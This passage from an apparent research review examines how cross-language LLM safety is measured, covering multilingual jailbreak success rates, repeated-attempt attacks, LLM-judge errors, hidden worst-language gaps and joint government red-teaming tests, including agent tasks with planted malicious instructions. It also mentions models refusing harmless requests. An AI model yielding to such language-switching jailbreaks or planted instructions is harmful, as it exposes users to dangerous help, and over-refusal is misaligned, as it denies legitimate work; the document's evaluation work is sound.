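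A prompt can also lose its force even when the translation is perfect. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ, and in 12 they found either a concept foreign to their culture, such as American Social Security numbers or the FBI, or a request that sounded less threatening in their language. The sample is small, but it supports using local prompts.

### When two rates are comparable

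*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. Its examples come from jailbreak studies, but both conditions apply equally well to comparisons between languages.

Studies often fail the first condition by allowing different numbers of attempts. One paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. It generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and picked the most promising, while the rival got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, 392 attempts will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain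 requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

Yong and colleagues' figure of 79% for GPT-4 has the same flaw, but the effect is small because the English rate was 1%, so four attempts in English could have succeeded on at most about 4% of requests. For a model with an English rate of 20%, extra attempts alone could account for a large apparent gap. Results also depend on which requests are counted. In the 79-language study, changing this altered the rank of nine of the ten models.

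The number of attempts matters more in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more likely to give both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. English responses varied least. Suppose a model has an unsafe-response rate of 10% in both English and Javanese. In English, it always fails on the same 10 of 100 requests, while in Javanese it fails on each request one time in ten. Testing each request once would show no gap. But someone who sent every request ten times would get at least one harmful answer to 10 of them in English and about 65 in Javanese.

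A study with one run per prompt cannot show how a model would hold up against a persistent attacker. Its results for individual prompts are also noisy. In a simulation Zhang and colleagues used to choose the number of runs, the single factor they had built into the data explained 24% of the variation with one run and 73% with ten.

The second condition is that the test prompts must be harmful. Given the English wording, GPT-5.2 classified 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless. One of the harmless prompts is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing to answer it counts as a safe response, so a model that refuses more prompts of every kind in Korean, for example, will look safer in Korean.

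Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a set of 160 English prompts that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. The study that introduced the set had reported a particularly high attack success rate in this category.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

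Few research teams can afford to have fluent speakers grade thousands of answers in ten languages, so most use an LLM judge. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and two members of their team checked it by grading 300 responses, 30 in each language. Their grades matched GPT-5.2's on 93.2% and 96.6% of the responses, with Cohen's kappa of 0.80 and 0.83.

The agreement scores are good evidence that the judge was reliable overall, but weak evidence about any one language. Average kappa was 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and about 0.73 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. If only three of 30 responses are harmful and the judge misses one, kappa falls from 1.00 to 0.78. Native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the team used Google Translate for the others. The perfect score in Swahili therefore means GPT-5.2's labels matched those of people reading a machine translation.

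A larger check used two more judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 945 responses per language. The three judges disagreed on the safety of 16.0% of responses in Javanese and 11.6% in Bengali, compared with 9.5% in English. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, and that of the least safe Grok configuration from 28.8% to 32.7%. Differences of a few points between studies with different judges are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in safety.

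For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues measured how closely 14 judges agreed with human graders. Kappa for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.80 on the original English prompts and 0.65 on their Korean translations. Kappa was lower in Korean for 13 of the 14 judges, and the average drop across all 14 was 0.08. The exception was Kanana 2, a Korean model, whose kappa was about the same in both languages. The human graders agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.87 across all versions of the prompts.

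Each of these figures comes from fewer than 100 tasks, and all the judges graded the same answers, so a few difficult Korean items could have lowered most of the scores. Grading was also harder than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the judge mainly had to tell refusals from help. The judges in *ROK-FORTRESS* had to answer detailed questions about each response. This may explain the lower overall agreement, but not the drop from English to Korean.

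Lee and colleagues responded by choosing their judges more carefully. The panel of three that did best on the English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 on those prompts but only 0.75 on Korean prompts with a Korean setting. They chose a different panel, which included the Korean model HyperCLOVA X and scored at least 0.78 on every version of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge but refused to grade about a fifth of the items, presumably because of their content. Human graders who reviewed a sample of responses from five models also found less harm in Korean for all five, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

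The evidence is weaker for languages with less data. Akinode and colleagues found that their judge agreed with native speakers on 65% of answers overall, and less often in lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts.

Many studies that use an LLM as a judge never check its accuracy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers, only four of them about safety or toxicity. In 23 of the papers, researchers had compared the judge's ratings with human ratings or existing labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English, where the check was least needed. Fifteen papers relied on judges from a single model family. The review also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tended to score answers higher than people did, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. In safety grading, a judge could mistake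 fluent nonsense for harmful help, or miss dangerous instructions because it processes the language poorly.

### How judge errors create or hide a gap

Let *r* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels harmful. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the measured rate will on average be

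*m* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

If *s* or *f* differs between languages, the measured rate can differ too, even when the true rate is the same. The table gives an invented example.

| Language | True rate | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers mislabelled | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 95% | 2% | 11.3% |
| Language A | 10% | 90% | 8% | 16.2% |
| Language B | 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |

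In language A, the judge creates a gap of about five points where there is none. In language B, the model is twice as unsafe as in English, but the measured rates are almost the same.

A judge that is equally accurate in two languages can still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from one system and mislabels more safe answers from the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that even a small difference in the judge's error rates can reverse a comparison. In its example, a new version of a system is two points better than the old one, but it scores 0.25 points lower because the judge is three points less likely to recognise its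 good answers.

Safe answers mislabelled as harmful distort the measured rate most when a model is nearly always safe. If 1% of its answers are harmful and the judge has the error rates shown for English, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the answers labelled harmful are safe.

By the same arithmetic, judge error is a more plausible explanation for some of the gaps in earlier experiments than for others. In the MultiJail replication with 13 recent models, the average gap between low- and high-resource languages was 2.3 points. A judge that wrongly flagged three more of every 100 safe answers in the low-resource languages would produce the whole gap. Grok's difference between English and Bengali is much harder to explain this way. If the true rate of harmful answers without reasoning had been 35.4% in both languages, the judge would have had to miss nearly half of the harmful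 answers in Bengali, and the human checks showed no sign of errors on that scale.

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For language A, this gives (16.2 − 8) / (90 − 8) = 10%, which is correct. The error rates must come from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that about 200 labelled examples would narrow the margin of error to about five percentage points either way in one typical case. That is enough to confirm a 20-point gap but not a two-point gap. A random sample of 30 answers per language would be far too small, since at a true rate of 10% it would contain only about three harmful answers.

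A correction based on the judge's errors in English can be wrong for other languages. In the example above, applying it to both languages would give 15.3% for language A and 10.3% for language B, so the false gap would remain and the real one would stay hidden. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. A correction based on one model's answers made the more accurate model look worse, with a margin of error that seemed to rule out the opposite result.

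### Checks for a cross-language safety study

Several of these checks follow recommendations by Chouldechova and colleagues and by the review of multilingual judges.

- Each request has an English version with the same content, and the model gets the same number of attempts in every language. The study states how it combines the attempts into one rate.
- The researchers run each prompt several times and report how much the answers vary.
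- Fluent speakers check the translations, starting with the prompts that show the largest gaps, and the researchers recalculate the results without the faulty ones.
- People confirm that each request is harmful in the setting where the study uses it. A matching set of harmless requests shows whether a low unsafe-response rate comes from refusing everything.
- Graders record deflections separately from refusals.
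- Fluent speakers grade a sample of answers in every language, large enough to estimate both kinds of judge error. The sample includes extra harmful answers if these are rare.
- A second judge from a different developer grades at least part of the data, and the main conclusion holds with either judge.
- The study reports gaps in both directions, including any models that are less safe in English.

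## What average scores hide

Even if a test has sound prompts and accurate grading, averaging its results across languages can hide a gap. A model can score well on average and still fail badly in a language that few of its users write in. Most multilingual safety benchmarks publish a score for each language, so gaps tend to go unnoticed because people quote only the average or because nobody tested the language.

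### Three scores from the same results

Suppose a developer measures a model's unsafe-response rate in five languages and knows each language's share of the model's use. The last column is the product of the two figures.

| Language | Share of use | Unsafe-response rate | Contribution to weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 1% | 0.80 points |
| Spanish | 12% | 1.5% | 0.18 points |
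| Hindi | 6% | 3% | 0.18 points |
| Swahili | 1.5% | 8% | 0.12 points |
| Yoruba | 0.5% | 20% | 0.10 points |

The usage-weighted average is the sum of the last column, 1.38%. The plain average of the five rates is 6.7%, and the worst-group result is 20%. If the developer's limit is 2%, the model passes on the weighted average and fails on the other two.

The weighted average estimates what share of all harmful requests will get a harmful answer. It assumes that harmful requests are spread across languages in the same proportions as ordinary use, but attackers can easily change those proportions by switching languages. If 5% of all harmful requests moved from English to Yoruba, the average would rise to 2.33% and the model would fail.

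The plain average is the expected rate in a language picked at random from the list, so it depends on which languages are on it. Adding five European languages with a rate of 1.5% each would lower the average from 6.7% to 4.1% without any change to the model.

The worst-group result is the rate that speakers of the least protected language face. An attacker who can write in any of the five languages can do at least that well. The result does not measure how many people are affected.

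Yoruba has so little weight in the weighted average that the model would still pass, at 1.78%, if it answered every harmful request in Yoruba. Cutting the rate of harmful answers in English from 1% to 0.8% would improve the average more than eliminating every harmful answer in Yoruba, so a team judged on that average has little reason to work on Yoruba.

Benchmarks often lack usage data and pool all the prompts, so each language's weight in the average depends on how many prompts it has. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example with 90 test items from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about every item in the first group and wrong about every item in the second is 90% accurate overall.

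### What real averages have hidden

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) revisits the 2023 XSafety results and reports each model's worst score alongside its average. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | English | Average | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
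| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT has the best average score, but PaLM 2 scores best when each model is judged by its worst language. Yong and colleagues warn that Vicuna's average could create a false sense of safety. The average did rank Vicuna last of the four models, but it didn't show how badly Vicuna did in Bengali. The English score was much more misleading, since it ranked Vicuna second.

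The averages also cover different languages. Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. On the eight languages with scores for both models, Vicuna averages 78.9 and Llama 2 averages 77.5, which reverses their order.

All four models are obsolete, but averages for newer models can hide just as much. In the replication of MultiJail on 13 recent models, the gap averaged 2.3 points but was 17.4 points for one model.

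Safety filters can vary even more across languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites results from RabakBench, a safety test built for Singapore. The filter WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.9% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3% in Tamil. The average, about 41%, is far from both scores. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5% in Singlish and 0.06% in Chinese. Chinese has far more digital text than Tamil, so a developer who checks only low-resource languages can't find every weak spot.

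Averaging the two kinds of error can also hide a problem. In another test that Mustafa and Wu describe, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as unsafe. A score that combined the two errors could be the same across all three languages. In an extreme case they also report, filters that block any text to which a language model assigns a low probability rejected 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

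A score for one language is itself an average over the ways people write it. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were colloquial. Yet 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review do not account for dialect or code-switching.

### How reporting by group became standard advice

Publishing separate results for each group predates chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- or two-page document on its intended uses, limits and performance. The document would report results by group and by combinations of groups, with confidence intervals.

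Medicine and car safety provide precedents for evaluating results by group. The US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trial results by age, race and gender in 1998. Doctors had given women overdoses of some drugs because the trials had included only men. Crash tests began to use dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

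One of the paper's two sample cards covers a filter, the toxicity classifier in Google's Perspective API. The card shows that the first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version treated them much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have revealed the problem sooner.

A fault can be confined to one combination of dialect and topic. A filter might do well in Arabic overall and on self-harm overall, but miss requests about self-harm in Moroccan Arabic. Breaking scores down further, however, leaves fewer test prompts in each group.

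Barocas and colleagues also advise on how to express a gap. In the five-language example, Spanish is only half a percentage point worse than English, but its speakers get harmful answers 50% more often. Both figures are correct, and quoting only one can make the gap look trivial or alarming. They also recommend reporting failures instead of successes, because readers stop noticing differences between scores near 100. A model that is 98% safe in one language and 96% safe in another looks about equally good in both, but it fails twice as often in the second.

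### What a score for each language costs

A score for each language is useful only if it rests on enough prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful prompts in Swahili. If its true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, so one run can't show that the rate is much below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

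Comparing two languages can take far more prompts. The table gives the number needed in each language for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

| True unsafe-response rates | Prompts needed per language |
|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | about 50 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,100 |
| 1% and 1.5% | about 7,750 |

Severe failures like the one in Yoruba therefore take few prompts to find, and there is little excuse for missing them. Moderate gaps take many more, though using translations of the same prompts in both languages reduces the number. If three quarters of the prompts that fail in the safer language also fail in the other, about 590 prompts are enough to tell a 2% failure rate from a 4% one.

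Lee and colleagues report that adapting a task with local references from English to Korean took 30 to 60 minutes, and translating one without them took 10 to 25. Another project in Mustafa and Wu's review paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. At those rates, adapting 1,100 tasks would cost roughly $10,000 to $60,000 per language. Short, plain requests would cost less than Lee and colleagues' tasks, which each include a jailbreak prompt, a harmless counterpart and a set of grading questions.

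### False alarms among many languages

Testing more languages also produces more differences by chance. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 2% in each of 20 languages, and the developer tests each language with 300 different prompts. The chance that a given language scores 4% or worse is about 2%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 30%. Typically, the worst language would score about 3.7% and the best about 0.7%. A reader could easily conclude that the model was five times as safe in one language as in another.

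Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem affects nearly all the usual measures of inequality between groups, including the difference between the best and worst scores. Random error spreads the scores out, so these measures exaggerate the true differences on average. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the exaggeration has a simple form:

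expected variance of the scores = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

In the 20-language example, the languages are equally safe, so the true variance is zero. But each score has a sampling variance of 2 × 98 / 300 = 0.65 squared percentage points, so the scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Subtracting 0.65 from the observed variance corrects for this.

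Lum and colleagues add a second correction because bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds random error of its own. In their test on a standard income dataset, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not. They also warn against simply dropping small groups instead, which would exclude people whom the technology may already serve badly.

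Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory tests, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory tests, which are designed to establish whether a particular gap is real. A developer could use fewer prompts by combining the two, first testing all 20 languages with 300 prompts each, then retesting every language that scored 3% or worse with 1,100 new prompts. If every language had a true rate of 2%, about three would need retesting, for a total of 9,300 prompts, compared with 22,000 for testing all 20 languages with 1,100 prompts each. The first round would still miss a language with a true rate of 4% about 15% of the time.

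The second round needs new prompts because the developer picked those languages for their bad first-round scores, which were partly bad luck. Combining both rounds would leave some of that bad luck in the final estimate.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a statistical method that adjusts each language's score towards the average of all the languages. The less data a language has, the larger the adjustment. In its simplest form, the adjusted rate is

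*w* × (the language's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the average rate)

with *w* = *B* / (*B* + *S*). Here *B* is the variance of the true rates between languages, and *S* is the sampling variance of the language's own score.

Suppose the average rate is 3% and the true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, so *B* is 1. A language scores 6% on 300 prompts. If we use the average rate to estimate the sampling variance, *S* is 3 × 97 / 300 = 0.97 and *w* is 0.51, which gives an adjusted rate of 4.5%. With the same score on 1,100 prompts, *w* would be 0.79 and the adjusted rate would be 5.4%.

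This prevents most false alarms. If 20 languages are equally safe, the corrected variance between them will be close to zero, and the method will move every score close to 2%.

The adjustment can also hide a real outlier. Suppose the developer estimates the average and the spread from well-tested languages, then tries only 50 prompts in Yoruba, and 10 of them get harmful answers. The raw rate is 20%, but *S* is now 5.8 and *w* is only 0.15, so the adjusted rate is 5.5%. If the true rate were 5.5%, the chance of 10 or more harmful answers in 50 would be less than one in a thousand.

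The method went wrong because it treated Yoruba as much like the other languages. Barocas and colleagues consider mixed-effects models, which include partial pooling, well suited to analysing groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as race and gender together. But they caution that these models often rely on strong assumptions about the data. Low-resource languages are especially prone to this error because they tend to have the fewest test prompts and are also the most likely to be unusual.

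Including Yoruba when estimating the spread would help, because its extreme score would make *B* larger and the adjustment smaller. A developer could also pool only similar languages, but Ivanova's results for Tajik, a close relative of Persian, suggest that similarity can be misleading. The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw rate and the number of prompts beside each adjusted rate, so readers can still see 10 failures in 50 prompts.

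### What benchmarks cover and disclose

No way of combining scores can reveal a gap in a language that nobody tested. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a "worst-group result" is the worst result among the languages tested.

Much LLM safety research covers only English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers published at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024, then removed the 28% that were not about LLM safety. Papers that studied only English outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room to examine any of them closely.

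About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. A reader could easily mistake a result about English for one about the model in general.

The search covered only abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", so it will have missed some work on hate speech and toxicity. But the researchers chose these conferences because they considered them more linguistically diverse than the main machine-learning conferences, where the imbalance may be worse. The review ends in 2024, before most of the multilingual tests of recent models.

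Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks, including 27 on safety, from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of their design. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 that test general ability. Researchers evidently can collect test data in these languages, but they have seldom done so for safety.

The review's own scores do not support its claim that "aggregate metrics that obscure cross-language variation" are a recurring fault in the field. Reporting results separately by language was the safety benchmarks' strongest aspect, with an average score of 1.44 out of 2. The seven benchmarks that scored zero each cover only one language, so they had nothing to separate. Of the other 20, 19 got full marks. The scores are somewhat subjective, since a second rater gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, but the rating alone is unlikely to explain a pattern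 this clear.

Published breakdowns by language can also mislead. In a shared competition to detect hate speech, the best system scored higher in Bodo (F1 of 0.85), a low-resource language of north-eastern India, than in English (0.81). The Bodo texts were easier, and their labellers agreed with each other more often. Scores for different languages are therefore comparable only if the test sets are similar in difficulty and quality.

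### The case for a single score

The industry consortium MLCommons takes a different approach with AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. Each chatbot gets an overall grade from "Poor" to "Excellent" and a separate grade for each of 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) argue in *AILuminate* that people without technical expertise need one clear grade, and that specialists can use the more detailed results.

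AILuminate has expanded slowly beyond English. Version 1.0 initially covered only English. By February 2025, MLCommons had added French and promised Chinese and Hindi later that year. As of 2026, MLCommons lists a Chinese version of the safety test but publishes results only for English and French, and Hindi is still in development. The jailbreak test is available only in English. For African languages, Ghosh and colleagues report a shortage of both capable models and automated graders.

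The delay may be partly due to the number of prompts, which is over 24,000 per language. The official test uses the private half. An "Excellent" grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers, or fewer than 12 in 12,000, and that is enough prompts to make the overall grade meaningful. The grades for individual hazards are less certain. If the private prompts are divided equally, each hazard has 1,000, and getting no unsafe answers would only show that the rate is below about 0.3%.

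The lower grades are based on comparing a chatbot with a reference system. A chatbot graded "Good" gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as that system. If MLCommons measured the reference separately in each language, the same grade could allow very different rates of unsafe answers. For example, if the reference system answered 2% of English prompts and 8% of Hindi prompts unsafely, a "Good" chatbot could answer 3% of the English prompts and 12% of the Hindi ones unsafely.

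Lum and colleagues give another reason to use summaries. A developer may have hundreds of candidate models, and nobody can compare hundreds of 20-bar charts by eye. They propose a better summary that measures how much performance varies between groups and corrects for random error.

An average is also more precise than the score for any single language. If 20 languages each have a true rate of 2% and are each tested with 300 different prompts, the margin of error is about ±1.6 percentage points for one language and ±0.35 points for the average. A small decline between two versions of a model might therefore show up in the average but not in any single language. An average with a fixed list of languages and fixed weights also makes it harder for a company to advertise only its best results.

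These are good reasons to publish an average, but none requires leaving out the scores behind it. In the five-language example, adding "worst language: Yoruba, 20%" beside the 1.38% would take one line.

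## Tests by governments and outside groups, and what developers disclose

Governments that test AI systems together can supply the fluent speakers that many research teams lack. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes that evaluate AI systems. According to UK AISI (2026), the British member, it started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

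### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's institute led a test of safeguards in ten languages, and every other member except the United States took part. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They call the models Model A and Model B without saying which is which. The tests took place in the months up to February 2025, so both models are now old.

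The English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The partners translated them into nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The Cantonese set had only 148 prompts and the Persian set 248, so the models can have received at most about 5,300 translated prompts. The official count is over 6,000, which is close to the 6,291 that full sets in all nine languages would have contained. Neither the Cantonese nor the Persian set included jailbreaks, which makes their overall scores hard to compare with the other languages' scores.

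People at the partner institutes labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, based on both safety and relevance. Averaged over languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Both models scored within about 10–15% of their English results in every language. The table gives the main finding for each language and how often an LLM judge disagreed with the human labels.

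| Language | Compared with English | Judge disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| French | about 1 point apart overall, but 8–10 points worse on jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Japanese | jailbreaks worked 63.7% of the time on one model (English: 26.3%) and 33% on the other (English: 23%) | 18.9% |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Mandarin | worse for both models | 10.6% |
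| Persian | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable only in Persian | 8.9% |
| Cantonese | no significant difference | 5% or less |
| Malay | generally worse | 5% or less |
| Swahili | only about half of answers to jailbreaks acceptable for at least one model | 5% or less |
| Telugu | inconsistent, with many irrelevant answers | 15.0% |

The clearest gaps are in the jailbreak results. If the Korean counts cover both models, the jailbreak success rate was about 14 points higher in Korean than in English. In French, the models did worse on jailbreaks but 6–8 points better on one set of privacy questions, which helps explain the small overall gap. On privacy as a whole, the models scored lower in English than in the best language, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B.

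The Frontier Model Forum cites this test as evidence that safety training can degrade outside English. The jailbreak results only partly support that claim, because they measure only whether a prompt can make a model ignore an earlier instruction, such as an order to keep a password secret, and not whether the model would help with a crime. The testers also put the instruction and the attack in a single message, while a real product would normally keep its own instructions separate. A model that gives away a password in Japanese has a weakness that should concern product developers, but it may still refuse to help with violence.

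### What counted as an answer in each language

The models often replied in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. The other model used Mandarin for 43% and a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin for 42%. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. These scores therefore show how safely the models handled questions in Cantonese or Telugu, but provide little evidence about the safety of the text they write in those languages.

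Many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. The same problem made Amharic look safer than Swahili in *TukaBench*.

Answers labelled acceptable could also differ considerably in quality. Asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but disagreed only mildly in Persian. When asked in English how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, a model recommended reporting the neighbour and avoiding contact. When asked in Persian, it recommended a direct conversation. The Persian prompts were in formal Persian, which differs substantially from what people may type to a chatbot. The Canadian team that assessed them recommends that future tests cover variation within the language.

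Some prompts stopped being harmful when their setting changed. The Cantonese evaluation assumed a user from Hong Kong living in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired, so a request meant to test copyright protection was legitimate. A Malay translator rendered "forge" handwriting as "copy", and this more neutral word affected the answer. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, and the rest to people grading similar answers differently.

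### How much harm the judge missed

The judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, where disagreement was low, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the disagreement.

Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 Japanese answers from each model, which shows what kind of mistakes the judge made.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
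|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable answers, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The automated judge never rejected an acceptable answer, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. Using the judge alone would have given half the true unsafe rate or less. In many of the disagreements across the whole test, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

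The judge also missed many refusals. In Persian, it recognised refusals only at the start of an answer, but the models often gave their reasons before declining. Vij and colleagues suggest that models avoid blunt refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Persian because speakers would find them impolite. Whatever the cause, a judge that looks for refusals at the start, as in English, will undercount them in these languages.

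The headline disagreement figures probably include these errors about refusals, so they overstate how often the judge was wrong about safety. In the Japanese breakdown, the judge was wrong about acceptability in 7.4% of cases and about refusal in 19.9%. In French, it agreed with people on acceptability 97% of the time, although the headline disagreement is 8.3%.

The human labels may have agreed with the judge's too often. Annotators could see its verdicts while they worked, and in some languages, including Telugu and Persian, one person did all the grading. Low disagreement in Swahili or Malay could therefore mean either that the judge was accurate or that the annotator tended to accept its verdicts.

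### AI agents in nine languages

A later joint test covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The partners gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi replacing Cantonese and Malay (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks asked directly for help with fraud or with obtaining private information. In others, the request was harmless but led the agent to a file containing malicious instructions, or left out a detail the agent needed to act safely. All the tools were simulated, so the agents' actions could not affect real people.

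The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. The smaller, open model passed 14% to 35% and averaged about 23%.

Not all of the remaining tasks were safety failures, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Translation made such failures more likely, because a tool could stop working if the translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code. A low pass rate in Telugu could therefore be partly due to broken tools.

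The combined pass rate was about 40% in English and about 35% across all languages. With 312 results in English, chance alone could move the English rate by about five points either way. English had the advantage only in the larger model, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

The test used two LLM judges, which did worse than the judge in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both tended to be more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter.

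### What a contest can show about rates

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has also run red teaming contests, in which people try to make models fail. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers one held with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Fifty-four specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in person in Singapore, and another 308 people from seven countries joined online.

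Participants asked everyday questions in English and a regional language, and flagged any answer that contained a cultural stereotype. They did not know which model they were using. The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia. Annotators accepted 1,335 of the answers flagged in person and 1,887 of those flagged online. These are the in-person results:

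| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Accepted as biased | 408 | 927 |
| Share accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA reports that regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted answers and takes this as a sign of weaker guardrails in those languages. But they also accounted for 62.5% of the flagged answers, so they would have made up most of the accepted answers even if the acceptance rate had been the same for regional languages as for the rest.

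The 49.2% and 67.2% figures are the shares of flagged answers that annotators accepted as biased. They leave out answers that nobody flagged, so the difference between them doesn't show how much more often the models gave biased answers. Suppose a model gives 20 biased answers to 200 questions in English and does the same in Thai. If participants flag all the biased answers plus 20 unbiased ones in English and 10 in Thai, annotators will accept 50% of the flagged answers in English and 67% in Thai, although the model is equally biased in both.

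The graders also differed, as staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the results and that participants gave different prompts to different models. Its report still mistakenly describes 55.6% as the share of "all prompts" about race, ethnicity and religion that succeeded in English. According to the table behind that figure, it is the share of flagged answers that were accepted (115 of 207).

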